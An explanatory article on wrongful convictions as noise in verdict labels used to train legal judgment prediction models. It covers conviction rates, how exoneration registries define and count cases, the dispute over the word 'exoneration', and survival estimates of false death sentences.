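# Wrongful convictions as errors in verdict labels

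## What a guilty verdict records, and how it becomes a label

A false conviction is the conviction of a person who did not commit the crime. False convictions matter in machine learning as well as in criminal law, because researchers train and test models on past court cases. A model predicts the outcome of a case from a description of it, and researchers mark the prediction correct when it matches the court's decision. A verdict label is the court's outcome, guilty or not guilty, used as the correct answer for a case in a dataset. If the court convicted an innocent person, the label is still "guilty". Whether that label is wrong depends on what "guilty" is supposed to stand for.

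### How convictions come about

In the United States a court can convict a defendant after a jury trial, after a trial before a judge alone (a bench trial), or on the defendant's own guilty plea, without a trial. In state courts in 1994, 89% of convictions for felonies (the more serious crimes) followed a guilty plea, 6% a jury trial and 5% a bench trial, according to the *Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics 1996*. By 2002 the share from pleas was 95%, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics (2004), the statistical arm of the US Department of Justice. The Vera Institute of Justice, a research and reform organisation, later found a share of 97% in the large urban state courts it studied and 90% in federal court, as reported in Route Fifty's *Plea Bargaining Needs to be More Transparent, Report Argues* (2020).

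Murder is an exception to this pattern. In 1994, 35% of state murder convictions came from juries and 58% from guilty pleas, compared with 6% and 89% for burglary. Evidence about how well juries perform is therefore far more relevant to murder convictions than to convictions for a typical felony.

Most of these convictions receive very little scrutiny. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) reported in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* that about 95% of US felony convictions rest on negotiated pleas, which courts take in routine proceedings where nobody presents evidence. Most convicted defendants never have a lawyer again after conviction, and the appeals they do bring seldom concern guilt or innocence. The 95% figure may slightly overstate the share of pleas that were negotiated. Brown and Langan (1998), in *State Court Sentencing of Convicted Felons,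 1994*, warned against treating the share of convictions that come from guilty pleas as the share that involved a plea bargain, in which a prosecutor offers a lighter charge or sentence in return for the plea. Whether or not a plea was bargained, the court hears no evidence. Some innocent people also plead guilty, and prisoner surveys have tried to measure how often this happens.

### Act, proof and status

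Suppose a database lists a man charged with burglary as "guilty." The entry could mean that he broke into the house. This is factual guilt, which doesn't depend on what any court decides. The entry could also mean that the prosecution proved its case beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard criminal law requires. Or it could refer to his legal guilt, meaning that he is validly convicted and the state may imprison him and hold the conviction against him later.

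Usually all of these are true at once, so people move from one to another without noticing. The law distinguishes them. In *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*, Pardo (2026) points out that in ordinary speech only something true can be proven, whereas in law a fact counts as "proven" once a party has met its burden of proof. The court then treats the fact as true and attaches consequences to it, even though it may be false.

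When US judges review whether the evidence was sufficient, they ask whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict, not whether it was the only correct one. Pardo argues that in a case that properly goes to a jury, the evidence permits either verdict. Two juries could therefore hear the same witnesses and return opposite verdicts without either breaking a rule, and a dataset would then contain near-identical cases with opposite labels.

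A conviction on a guilty plea gives even less information about proof, because no trial has tested the prosecution's evidence. It records only the defendant's admission and the legal status that follows. The admission is some evidence that the defendant committed the act, but a person who risks a long sentence at trial has reasons to admit guilt even if innocent.

"Innocent" also has two meanings. LLRX's *The Age of Innocence* (2011), an article in an online law journal, distinguishes legal innocence from factual innocence. A person is legally innocent if something such as a coerced confession, withheld evidence or an incompetent defence lawyer made the conviction invalid, and factually innocent if the court convicted the wrong person or no crime took place. A court that throws out a conviction may have found only a legal defect, which is one reason an exoneration does not always establish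 factual innocence.

### False verdicts and unjustified verdicts

Appeal courts use the word "error" for a breach of the rules, such as a judge letting in evidence that the jury should not have heard or misstating the law to the jury. In *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2006), the philosopher of science Larry Laudan uses the word differently. By his definition, an error occurs when the system deems an innocent person guilty or fails to find a guilty person guilty, even if everyone followed the rules. It is therefore also an error when a court accepts a guilty plea from an innocent defendant.

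Laudan distinguished false verdicts from invalid ones, which the evidence does not justify. In the terms Pardo reports, a material error is a finding that does not match reality, and a probatory error is a misapplication of the standard of proof. Either error can occur without the other, as two invented cases show.

Three strangers see a robbery in good light, and each separately picks the same man out of a fair line-up. He has no alibi and owns a jacket like the robber's. A jury convicts him, and years later it turns out that the robber was someone who looked very much like him. The verdict was false, but the evidence justified it. In another case, a jury convicts a woman of arson because her neighbours dislike her and there is a rumour about an insurance policy. She did start the fire, so the verdict is true, even though the jury did not have enough evidence to convict her.

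If a label records whether the defendant committed the act, the robbery case is labeled wrongly and the arson case correctly, but the reverse is true if it records whether guilt was proved. Laudan also suggested that trials that obey the current rules might produce more false verdicts than trials that break some of them, because he thought many of the rules obstruct the truth. That claim is much weaker than the distinction between false and invalid verdicts, which doesn't depend on data about the effects of rules. He admitted that, for lack of such data, his book often relies on "armchair hunches" about those effects.

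*Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior* (Laudan, 2013) argues that jurors decide only whether the prosecution has proved guilt, so a verdict of not guilty leaves open whether the defendant did it. It suggests that lawyers who boast that an acquittal has vindicated their client should instead announce at least a 5–10% chance that the client did not commit the crime. The figure is a jibe at defence lawyers and isn't based on any measurement, but the reasoning holds. A "not guilty" label records at best that the proof fell short. US prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal, so a wrongful acquittal (the acquittal of a factually guilty defendant) does not get the review that a false conviction might, at least in principle, receive.

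### Two error rates with the same numerator

People who ask how often courts convict the innocent may mean either of two quantities. To distinguish them, suppose 1,000 defendants stand trial, of whom 900 committed the crime and 100 did not.

| | Convicted | Acquitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factually guilty | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Factually innocent | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 885 | 115 | 1,000 |

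The false conviction rate is the share of convictions that are false, here 30 out of 885, or 3.4%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent defendants tried whom the court convicts, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. The false conviction rate is the right one for estimating how many convicted prisoners are innocent. It would badly understate the risk to an innocent person about to stand trial, whose chance of conviction is the false positive rate.

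The gap comes from the mix of people on trial. Write *q* for the share of defendants who are innocent, *f* for the false positive rate and *t* for the share of guilty defendants whom the court convicts. Then

false conviction rate = *qf* / (*qf* + (1 − *q*)*t*).

With *q* = 0.1, *f* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.95, this gives 0.03/0.885, the 3.4% above. If police and prosecutors chose whom to charge less accurately, so that half the defendants were innocent, and the courts performed as before, the false conviction rate would rise to 24% while the false positive rate stayed at 30%. A low false conviction rate can therefore reflect careful charging as much as careful trials.

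Calculating the false positive rate from the false conviction rate also requires knowing how many acquitted defendants were innocent, which court records don't show. Suppose an investigator has established that 30 of the 885 convictions are false. If all 115 acquitted defendants were guilty, the courts convicted all 30 innocent defendants, and the false positive rate is 100%. If all 115 were innocent, the courts convicted 30 of 145 innocent defendants, and the rate is 21%.

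The false conviction rate and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because they share a numerator, and a small false conviction rate can be mistaken for an innocent person's risk of conviction. Dei Vecchi, in *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*, treats "false positives" and "false convictions" as names for the same thing. That is correct for the 30 people in the table, but the two rates have different denominators. Koppl (2018), in *Comment on Laudan*, writes of "a relatively low rate of false convictions, such as 3%" without stating the denominator. Most US convictions also come from pleas, so a false conviction rate for all convictions includes people who never had a trial, while a false positive rate for trials excludes them. The estimate that Gross and colleagues made for death sentences is a share of those convicted, so it does not measure an innocent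 defendant's risk.

### From verdicts to labels

Legal judgment prediction is the machine-learning task of predicting a court's decision from a text that describes the case. Its datasets pair each text with the outcome. One of the best-known is CAIL, a 2018 collection of Chinese criminal cases. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) found that existing datasets were heavily weighted towards guilty outcomes. To test on genuine acquittals, they assembled 3,412 real judgments from South Korean criminal courts. One of their measures is the false guilty rate, the share of cases labelled not guilty that a model calls guilty. It is calculated like a false positive rate, but uses the court's label in place of the truth about the defendant.

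Many datasets in the field contain no verdicts of guilt. *Vichara* (2026), a system for predicting the results of Indian appeals, uses 3,044 test cases from the 2024 dataset PredEx, each marked "granted" or "dismissed". If a convicted defendant brought the appeal, "dismissed" means that the conviction stands, which is a fact about legal status. In *ALARB* (2025), a benchmark of Saudi cases, the grader receives the judge's verdict and the model's prediction, and marks the prediction correct if it captures the essence of the judge's decision.

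Researchers also use case law to check what models assert about the law. *CaseFacts* (January 2026) uses 3,299 US Supreme Court decisions as the ground truth for checking legal claims, and its main score rewards a system only when it both judges the claim correctly and finds the right supporting case. Courts are a more reliable authority on the law than on the facts of a crime. The Supreme Court's holding on a legal question is the law until the Court changes its mind, whereas a jury's finding that a particular man robbed a particular shop does not make it true that he did.

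The fact description paired with each verdict label is not independent of the label either. Jeong and Lee observe that these descriptions come from written judgments and largely follow the prosecution's account. *LegalReasoner* (2025) rewrote its fact descriptions using the court's reasoning and final judgment, so that the text would hold enough information to reproduce the outcome. GPT-4 and then legal experts checked the results for passages that gave the outcome away. These checks guard against leaks, but they cannot add evidence the court never heard. In the robbery case above, the description would include the three eyewitnesses and the jacket but nothing about the other man.

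### Label noise

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a dataset. Whether a verdict is a wrong label depends on which the model is meant to predict, the defendant's legal status, the proof or the act. If the task is to predict what a court will do, a false conviction is a correct label, because the court did convict. If the task is to judge whether the evidence met the standard of proof, the noise consists of invalid verdicts. If the task is to judge whether the defendant committed the crime, the noise consists of false convictions and wrongful acquittals.

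Of the 1,000 defendants' labels, 75 are wrong, an overall noise level of 7.5%. The errors are concentrated in the "not guilty" labels, where 45 of 115 (39%) are wrong, compared with 30 of the 885 "guilty" labels (3.4%). The false conviction rate is thus the noise level within the "guilty" labels, while the false positive rate is the chance that an innocent defendant's case gets a wrong label.

Noise can also depend on the features of the case as well as the verdict, which is called instance-dependent noise. Suppose that 100 of the 885 convictions rest on a single eyewitness, and that 24 of the 30 false convictions are among them. Then 24% of the guilty labels in eyewitness cases are wrong, against under 1% in the rest. A model can learn errors that follow a pattern like this, whereas randomly scattered errors tend to average out in a large dataset.

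Unlike an invented table, a real dataset doesn't show which labels are wrong. As Gross and colleagues put it, false convictions are by definition unobserved when they occur, since a court that knew the defendant was innocent would not have convicted.

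## What exoneration registries count and miss

An exoneration is the official clearing of a convicted person after new evidence shows, sometimes years later, that the person was innocent. An exoneration registry is a database of the known cases. The main one in the United States is the National Registry of Exonerations, a joint project of the University of California, Irvine, the University of Michigan Law School and Michigan State University College of Law. Its main count starts in 1989, the year of the first DNA exoneration according to the registry's *Exonerations in the United States Map*. The database also holds earlier cases, which users can filter out.

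By July 2026 the registry had recorded 3,842 exonerations since 1989 and more than 35,982 years lost to imprisonment (Oliva, Maw and Cummings, 2026). In that New York University paper, *Conviction Integrity Work*, three former prosecutors discuss what the word "exoneration" means.

An exoneration registry is a natural place to start looking for wrong "guilty" labels in a dataset, but it misses false convictions that nobody managed to reopen and may include people who committed the crime. Both problems depend partly on how the registry defines an exoneration.

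### The definition, clause by clause

*Interpreting Registry Data*, from the National Registry of Exonerations, gives the full definition of an exoneration. It covers only people who were convicted of a crime, whether they pleaded guilty or were found guilty at trial. An innocent man who spends two years in jail awaiting trial and is then acquitted doesn't count.

To be counted as exonerated, a person must have gained relief from all the consequences of the conviction after a re-examination of the evidence. Partial relief is not enough, as Kerry Max Cook's case shows. Texas courts twice convicted him of murdering a young woman and sentenced him to death, according to the National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025). He won a new trial in 1997, and in 1999 he pleaded guilty in return for release on time served. Two months later, DNA tests linked genetic evidence from the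 victim's underwear to her former lover. Cook remained a convicted murderer until June 2024, when the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals ruled that he was actually innocent. His verdict label would have stayed "guilty" for 25 years after the DNA result.

Relief can take four forms. An authorized official or agency can declare the person factually innocent. A governor can grant a complete pardon, whether or not it mentions innocence. A court in the same jurisdiction can acquit the person of every charge factually related to the crime. A court or prosecutor can dismiss all the related charges. Only a declaration of innocence necessarily includes an official judgment that the person did not commit the crime.

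A pardon, acquittal or dismissal counts only if it came after new evidence of innocence. New evidence means evidence that was not presented at trial or, after a guilty plea, evidence that the defendant and the court did not know about at the time of the plea. The new evidence doesn't have to be the official reason for clearing the person, and often it isn't.

In 2019 the US Supreme Court threw out the conviction of Curtis Flowers, a death row prisoner in Mississippi, because of the prosecutor's race-based misconduct in jury selection, which had no bearing on whether Flowers had committed the murders. *More Than 600 Death Penalty Cases Overturned because of Prosecutorial Misconduct* (2026), a Davis Vanguard news article on research by the Death Penalty Information Center, reports that he was later fully exonerated. In May 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for another Mississippi prisoner, Terry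 Pitchford, whose case involved the same prosecutor and the exclusion of four Black prospective jurors. That ruling alone does not make Pitchford an exoneree, because the definition of exoneration also requires new evidence of innocence and an end to all the charges.

The last clause excludes people who meet all the other conditions if undisputed evidence shows that they knowingly possessed an object whose possession directly proves their guilt. Suppose police find heroin in a man's pocket during an illegal search, and a court later throws out his conviction. He is legally innocent, but he does not count as an exoneree if nobody disputes that he knew he was carrying heroin.

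The registry therefore requires more than legal innocence and less than proof of factual innocence. This leaves open who decides what counts as "evidence of innocence". Patricia Cummings, who used to run the conviction integrity unit that reviews past convictions for Philadelphia's prosecutor, infers from the registry's case summaries that a claim in the defence's court papers may be enough. Suppose a witness retracts her testimony and the prisoner's lawyers include the retraction in their petition. The judge orders a new trial because of discrimination in jury selection, without considering the retraction, and the prosecutor then drops the charges. According to Cummings, the registry may count this as an exoneration, although no court has assessed the only evidence that bears on innocence.

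### What a blank code means

The registry also assigns dozens of codes to each case for details such as the crime, the sentence and the factors that contributed to the conviction. Staff apply a code only when they have affirmative evidence for it. For example, they code a case for inadequate defence only if they know the lawyer did a grossly inadequate job, so a case that merely lacks documents about the lawyer doesn't get the code. The National Registry of Exonerations describes this as coding conservatively and warns that many of its totals are undercounts.

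A missing code means "not known". A researcher who treated a missing code for inadequate legal defense as "no" would conclude that good lawyers defended many exonerees when the registry had no information about those lawyers. The problem would be worst in thinly documented cases, such as those that ended in quick pleas.

Several other coding rules matter when someone matches the registry to court data:

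- The recorded crime is the crime of conviction, so if prosecutors charged a person with murder and the person pleaded guilty to manslaughter, the registry records manslaughter. This makes it easier to match an entry to a verdict label.
- "Years lost" runs from the first conviction to release. It excludes jail before conviction and time served for an unrelated crime, so the total of 35,982 years understates how long exonerees spent locked up.
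- The code for a conviction integrity unit means that a unit helped to secure the exoneration. It doesn't necessarily mean that the prosecutor's office concluded that the person was innocent.

### Why the counts keep changing

The National Registry of Exonerations added 196 cases in 2024, 49 of which were exonerations from earlier years. The count for any given year therefore keeps growing after its annual report comes out. The 2024 report, published in April 2025, listed 147 exonerations for 2024. A year later the count was 158, according to the registry's 2025 report, quoted in Levy (2026), *False or misleading forensic evidence remains a major factor*.

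The 2025 report lists 97 exonerations for 2025, as of 6 April 2026. This is the lowest total in any of the registry's annual reports since the one for 2013, which listed 87, and the registry expects it to rise as staff learn of more cases. The fair comparison is with the 147 first published for 2024, a fall of 34%, because the updated 2024 figure of 158, which would make the fall 39%, includes cases added over an extra year. Drug cases also make the yearly totals jump, because one corrupt police officer can lead to dozens of exonerations at once.

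A fall in exonerations in 2025 is almost no evidence of how many innocent people courts convicted that year, because exonerations can come decades after conviction. A Pennsylvania jury first convicted Subramanyam Vedam of murder in 1983, and he was exonerated in October 2025 after more than 40 years in prison. Patience Frazier pleaded guilty to manslaughter in Nevada in 2019 after a stillbirth. A judge threw out her conviction in 2021, but the case stayed open until a judge dismissed it in April 2025, so for those four years she had neither a conviction nor an exoneration.

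The National Registry of Exonerations warns that its reports "represent a moment in time" and says that it updates its website daily, often with older exonerations. A label can therefore change from "guilty" to "exonerated" because a staff member came across an old case, even though nothing new has happened in court. A dataset that uses the registry to correct its labels should record the date of the download.

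### The death row list

The Death Penalty Information Center, a non-profit that collects data on capital punishment, keeps a separate list of people exonerated after a death sentence. The list starts in 1973 and had reached 202 people by July 2026, according to Davis Vanguard. The Center's *Innocence By the Numbers* (2019, since updated) gives an average of 3.03 exonerations a year for 1973–1999 and 4.29 for 2000–2020. That works out to about 172 people through 2020, which leaves about 30 for the five and a half years since.

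The list overlaps with the National Registry, which recorded four people with death sentences among its 2024 exonerees, so the two totals can't be added. The 202 is also easy to confuse with the Center's count of more than 600 capital cases in which prosecutorial misconduct led to a reversal or an exoneration, equal to more than 6.3% of all death sentences since 1972. The 6.3% is not a false conviction rate, because many of these reversals concerned unfair arguments or withheld evidence, and some affected only the sentence. A prisoner whose sentence changes from death to life is still guilty in law and may well be guilty in fact.

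### Innocent people who never appear

Detection probability is the chance that a false conviction ever ends in exoneration. Exoneration requires several steps, and an innocent person can fail at any of them.

A prisoner is exonerated only if someone takes up the case. Emily Maw, who directed the Innocence Project New Orleans and later ran a conviction review unit for the city's prosecutor, points out that many innocent prisoners never find a lawyer who can bring them back to court. By the time others find one, witnesses may have disappeared and officials may have destroyed the physical evidence. Some prisoners plead to a lesser offence to get out, as Cook did, and others leave on parole or die in prison. Maw says in Oliva and colleagues that registered exonerees are "certainly only a fraction" of the innocent people who have gone to prison.

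The North Carolina Innocence Inquiry Commission, a state agency, has reviewed new evidence and investigated claims of innocence in a neutral role since 2007, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Elsewhere, prisoners depend largely on non-profit innocence organisations and conviction integrity units. One or both took part in 93 of the 147 exonerations first reported for 2024 (63%). The National Registry of Exonerations found that the number of exonerations without such help has stayed fairly level since 1989, apart from a few spikes. It attributes at least part of the growth in exonerations over the past 10 to 15 years to the spread of these organisations and units.

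Exoneration counts therefore depend heavily on location. All 15 of Pennsylvania's exonerations in 2024 came from Philadelphia, and the city's conviction integrity unit worked on eight of them. In Illinois, 17 of 20 came from Cook County, which includes Chicago, and 22 states had none in the first count. Philadelphia may well convict more innocent people than the rest of Pennsylvania, but it also had a unit looking for them. The registry noted in early 2025 that voters had just elected new chief prosecutors in Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston, all of which had active units, and that it was unclear whether the growth would continue. The low figure for 2025 is consistent with an end to that growth but can't confirm it, because late additions will raise the figure and a few large drug scandals can change any year's total.

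Exonerations are also concentrated among serious crimes. Murder accounts for 1,410 (39%) of the 3,659 cases that the registry had analysed by March 2025, but a far smaller share of convictions. Only one of the 147 exonerations first reported for 2024 was for a misdemeanour, a minor offence. Reopening a case takes years, and few lawyers can spend that long on a client who has already finished a six-month sentence. Exonerations for minor crimes are therefore a poor guide to how often courts convict innocent people of them.

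Exonerations also take a long time. People cleared in 2024 had lost an average of 13.5 years in prison. The registry never records a release date later than the exoneration date, so the average wait between conviction and exoneration was at least that long. Sandra Hemme, who falsely confessed to a murder in Missouri, had served more than 43 years. A dataset of verdicts from the past five years will therefore contain very few known false convictions, however many it actually contains.

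Finally, the registry lists an exoneration only if someone reports it or its staff find it. In a newsletter, the National Registry of Exonerations (2022) described five exonerees in Indiana whose legal claims would have expired if a support group called After Innocence had not found them through the database. Three of the five were in the database because students at Irvine had searched Indiana for unrecorded exonerations in 2018, and the registry thought it unlikely that it would have found them otherwise.

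### Cleared people who may be guilty

Timothy Hennis, a US Army sergeant, stood trial three times for the 1985 murders of a woman and two of her daughters in Fayetteville, North Carolina. A state jury convicted him in 1986, and the court sentenced him to death. The state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial, and a second jury acquitted him in 1989. In 2006, DNA from semen preserved from the woman's body matched Hennis. The Constitution barred the state from trying him again after the acquittal, but the federal government counts as a separate authority. The Army recalled him from retirement and tried him by court-martial, which convicted him in 2010 and sentenced him to death.

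Under the registry's definition, an acquittal at a retrial can count as an exoneration if new evidence of innocence has come to light. Suppose a researcher in 1990 had used Hennis's acquittal to correct his 1986 guilty verdict. If the later court-martial was right to convict him, the correction would have replaced a true label with a false one. The state acquittal still stands, so the state court records alone would still show Hennis as not guilty.

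DNA rarely settles the matter this clearly, and cases with weaker evidence are harder to judge. In the case of Charlotte Pleytez and Lombardo Palacios, whom a California court had convicted of murder in 2009, new evidence identified the real perpetrators. In Vedam's case, new evidence undermined a key prosecution witness and exposed mistakes in the forensic analysis of the bullet wounds. Evidence that destroys the prosecution's case is a good reason to free someone, and many of the people it frees are surely innocent. But it does not show who committed the crime, and a prosecutor may drop the charges simply because too little evidence remains for a trial. Maw says that treating every such dismissal as proof of factual innocence is "disingenuous."

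No one has measured what share of registered exonerees are factually guilty, but Philadelphia's conviction integrity unit graded its own cases. Its report for 2018–2021, which Cummings wrote, described some exonerees as "likely innocent", reported "affirmative evidence of innocence" for others, and mentioned only "the possibility of innocence" for others, but it listed all of them as exonerations. These grades would be more useful to someone correcting labels than a yes or no, because they would show which corrections are doubtful.

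### The dispute over the word

In June 2026, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court took up the meaning of "exoneration" in the case of Lavar Brown, who had not been exonerated. A jury had convicted Brown of a killing at a Rite Aid pharmacy in Philadelphia, and prosecutors had used that conviction to help obtain a death sentence against him for another murder. In 2021, District Attorney Larry Krasner's office told the court that misconduct by earlier prosecutors had tainted the Rite Aid case and that Brown should have a new trial, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The office also said that Brown was probably involved in the robbery and killing. In May 2023, a judge vacated the death sentence with the prosecutors' consent. Relatives of the two murder victims then asked the state Supreme Court to intervene, and it used a rarely exercised power to take up the case directly.

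In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Lavar Brown*, Dougherty (2026) wrote for a majority of four of the seven justices. According to News From The States, Justice Christine Donohue and Chief Justice Debra Todd agreed with part of the result and dissented from the rest, while Justice David Wecht dissented. Six justices thought the judge should not have overturned the conviction. Oliva and colleagues give the vote as 5–4, which is impossible on a court of seven. The majority also ruled that whenever the Philadelphia office agrees to relief in such a case, the judge must notify the state attorney general and allow that office to intervene.

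The ruling reflects a weakness in such cases. When the prosecutor agrees with the prisoner, nobody in the courtroom argues for the original verdict. One of the separate opinions, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), observes that nobody is then left to appeal a judge's mistake. As with a guilty plea, a dataset would record an outcome that the two sides had agreed on.

Krasner's office had agreed to relief in at least 120 cases since 2018, but the majority concluded that the office's "concession program is not an exoneration program". It used a dictionary definition of exoneration as the clearing of someone's name, or vindication, and added that "the dismissal of charges does not vindicate an individual's actual innocence". On that reading, many of the registry's entries would not count as exonerations. This discussion was part of the court's reasoning about whether to trust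 the office, not a binding ruling on the word's meaning.

Cummings and Maw reply that the court attacked a claim the office never made. The majority quoted the unit's definition, which refers to new evidence that leads to the dismissal of all charges, but left out the sentence before it, where the unit says that it uses the registry's criteria. Cummings wrote the report under criticism, so she has a personal stake, but its text supports her on this point. The majority's suspicion does have some basis. Maw concedes that journalists and advocates have called too many cases exonerations, and that this gave the court a reason to distrust all of them.

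People who use the word "exonerated" may have any of these definitions in mind, listed here from the broadest to the narrowest:

| Definition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Krasner's, as Cummings remembers it from a conference | Release from charges or accusations |
| Keith Findley's, in his 2011 article *Defining Innocence* | The court vacates the conviction and the charges end |
| National Registry of Exonerations | Relief from all consequences of the conviction, usually with new evidence of innocence |
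| The majority in Brown | Vindication, which it equates with actual innocence |
| Texas law, as Cummings describes it | Clear and convincing proof of factual innocence |

Findley argues that a person whose conviction is gone and who faces no charges regains the presumption of innocence everyone has before trial. The state has not proved guilt, so the law should treat the person as innocent. Maw agrees that "exoneration" should mean only this. Cummings objects that most of the public takes the word to mean that someone has proved they did not commit the crime, and that it would no longer distinguish those people. She also doubts that people would accept the idea, since many assume anyone facing a charge is guilty. Daniel Medwed, a professor at Northeastern University School of Law, separates a "semi-legal" use of the word, for people freed on grounds consistent with innocence, from a formal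 meaning in compensation statutes and some bail laws.

Findley's definition is a fair rule for how the state should treat people but a poor one for correcting labels about who committed a crime. It would change every dismissed case to "innocent", even when prosecutors still believe the defendant did it. The strict definition used by the majority in Brown would correct too few labels, because courts rarely rule on factual innocence. Cummings explains that most states don't let a prisoner seek release just by proving innocence. A judge usually decides whether the trial was fair, and courts reject most petitions on procedural grounds without hearing any new evidence. Texas is one of the few exceptions, which is why Cook could obtain a ruling of actual innocence there. A prisoner in Pennsylvania with the same DNA evidence might get only a new trial and a dismissal. The lack of an official finding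 of innocence is therefore weak evidence of guilt.

Under the registry's definition, a person can be an exoneree without a finding of factual innocence. Calvin Duncan's murder conviction was thrown out in 2011 under an agreement in which he pleaded guilty to lesser charges. After a new district attorney took office in New Orleans, Duncan had those convictions thrown out too. When he ran for clerk of the city's criminal court in 2025, Louisiana's attorney general publicly disputed his right to call himself an exoneree, on the grounds that nobody had ever found him factually innocent.

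Duncan won the election. The legislature then abolished the post by merging it with another, and the governor signed the law before Duncan could take office. A federal court held the law unconstitutional, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold within hours. In July 2026 a New Orleans grand jury indicted the attorney general for intimidation and malfeasance over her conduct in the dispute, and the Louisiana Supreme Court put the indictment on hold.

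The argument over the word "exoneration" may affect how many future cases reach the registry. Maw thinks that if the public and the courts treat every dismissal as a declaration of innocence, prosecutors will become less willing to admit that a conviction was unlawful. Cummings adds that courts in Pennsylvania and Missouri have grown more receptive to the argument that nobody should trust prosecutors' concessions. If they are right, some innocent prisoners will stay convicted, and the exoneration count will fall even if courts make as many mistakes as before.

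## The survival estimate for death sentences

Exoneration counts depend on how hard people look for innocent prisoners, and in the United States they look hardest on death row. Death sentences make up less than 0.1% of US prison sentences, but they accounted for about 12% of the known exonerations from 1989 to early 2012. Gross and colleagues reasoned that this search might be thorough enough to find most of the innocent people on death row. If so, exonerations there could give a minimum for the false conviction rate among death sentences. Their 2014 study put that minimum at 4.1%.

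### Scrutiny on death row

Almost every death sentence follows a jury trial, and the few capital defendants who plead guilty still go through a sentencing hearing that resembles a trial. Appeal courts review every death sentence, usually several times. Nearly all prisoners have lawyers for as long as they stay on death row. The prospect of an execution also makes lawyers more likely to pursue a plausible claim of innocence, and judges and governors more likely to accept it.

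Gross (2017), in *What We Think, What We Know and What We Think We Know*, estimated that, compared with robbery, exonerations per conviction were about 8.5 times as common for rape, 37 times as common for murder without a death sentence, and 210 times as common for death sentences. DNA evidence explains most of the gap between robbery and rape, but it can't explain the gap between rape and murder, since it featured in fewer than a quarter of murder exonerations. Gross thinks murder convictions may also be wrong more often, but not by a factor of 10 or 30, so he attributes most of the difference to the effort people put into reopening cases.

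### Why the raw share is too low

The 2014 study covers the 7,482 people whom US courts sentenced to death from 1973, when the first of the current death penalty laws took effect, to the end of 2004. The Bureau of Justice Statistics records when each of them left death row and how. The exonerations came from the Death Penalty Information Center's list. On 31 December 2004, the 7,482 stood as follows:

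| Status | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still on death row | 3,449 | 46.1% |
| Off death row, not exonerated | 2,675 | 35.8% |
| Executed | 943 | 12.6% |
| Died on death row of other causes | 298 | 4.0% |
| Exonerated | 117 | 1.6% |

The 1.6% figure underestimates the rate of false convictions, partly because many of the sentences were recent. Capital exonerations since 1973 had taken an average of 10.1 years from conviction, and many of the people on death row at the end of 2004 had been there for only a year or two.

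Two members of the team, Gross and O'Brien, had already tried to get around this problem by looking only at old sentences. In *Frequency and Predictors of False Conviction* (2008), they found that 95% of the exonerated prisoners had gone free within 20 years of conviction. They therefore took the 2,394 death sentences from 1973 to 1984, all at least 20 years old by the end of 2004, and counted 54 exonerations, or 2.3%. The 3,792 sentences from 1973 to 1989 had led to 86 exonerations, also 2.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 2.9%.

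Counting only old sentences allows time for exonerations, but the 2.3% figure still leaves out innocent people who left death row before anyone cleared them. Most people sentenced to death eventually have the sentence or conviction overturned, and most of those then serve life in prison. The lawyers and innocence organisations that worked on their cases tend to move on to prisoners who still face execution. In a footnote, Gross and O'Brien suggested estimating how many exonerations there would be if every prisoner stayed under threat of execution indefinitely, and the 2014 study did this.

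For the survival estimate, the team had to decide which exonerations happened under threat of execution. They included any exoneration that resulted from legal proceedings begun while the prisoner was on death row, even if release came later. John Thompson, sentenced to death in Louisiana in 1985, asked for a new trial in 2001 based on new evidence. The court only reduced his sentence to life. He appealed and won a new trial, and a jury acquitted him in 2003. His exoneration counts as under threat and is dated to 2001, when he left death row. The team also counted prisoners as under threat if they had left death row but prosecutors might still try to send them back.

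By this definition, 107 of the 117 exonerations happened under threat of execution, and the other 10 happened after the threat was removed. The team compared the two groups with a Cox model, a standard method for estimating how much faster an event happens in one group than in another. At the same time since conviction, prisoners no longer under threat were exonerated at 0.131 times the rate of those still on death row, or about an eighth (95% interval 0.064 to 0.266). Classifying exonerations by where the prisoner was on release would shrink this gap, but it would also count cases like Thompson's, which began on death row, as exonerations from life imprisonment.

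By itself, the ratio could mean that scrutiny drops sharply once the threat of execution is gone, or that courts resentence mostly guilty people. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the people courts resentence are more or less likely to be guilty than those who remain under threat of execution.

### Censoring and the Kaplan–Meier estimator

Researchers face the same difficulty in medical trials. If a patient moves abroad after two years, they know that she survived for two years but not what happened afterward. Statisticians call her record censored. Leaving her out would discard two years of information, and counting her as a survivor to the end of the trial would be a guess. Death row records contain many such cases. If a court resentences a prisoner after six years, researchers know that he was not exonerated in that time, but they cannot observe whether he would have been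 exonerated had he stayed on death row.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses each person's record for as long as it lasts. Suppose 100 people are sentenced to death in different years, with time measured from each person's conviction. To keep the arithmetic short, assume exonerations happen only at 5, 10 and 15 years.

| Years since conviction | On death row | Exonerated | Leave or reach the end of the records before the next date | Estimated chance of exoneration so far |
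|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 2 | 48 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 50 | 1 | 24 | 4.0% |
| 15 | 25 | 1 | | 7.8% |

At each date, the estimator divides the exonerations by the number of people still on death row. At 10 years that is 1 in 50, so 98% of those who had got that far without exoneration remained so. The chance of passing all three dates without exoneration is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.96 = 0.922, and the chance of exoneration by 15 years is therefore 7.8%. In general, if *d* people are exonerated at a given time out of *n* still at risk, the estimated chance of exoneration by time *t* is

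1 − the product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over every exoneration time up to *t*.

The raw share in the example is 4 out of 100, about half the survival estimate. They differ because 72 people's records ended early. The estimator assumes independent censoring, which here means that if those 72 had stayed, they would have been exonerated at the same rate as the people who did stay. If all 72 were guilty and would never have been cleared, the right answer would be 4%, and the estimate would be nearly twice that. If 10 of them would have been cleared, the right answer would be 14%, and the estimate would be far too low.

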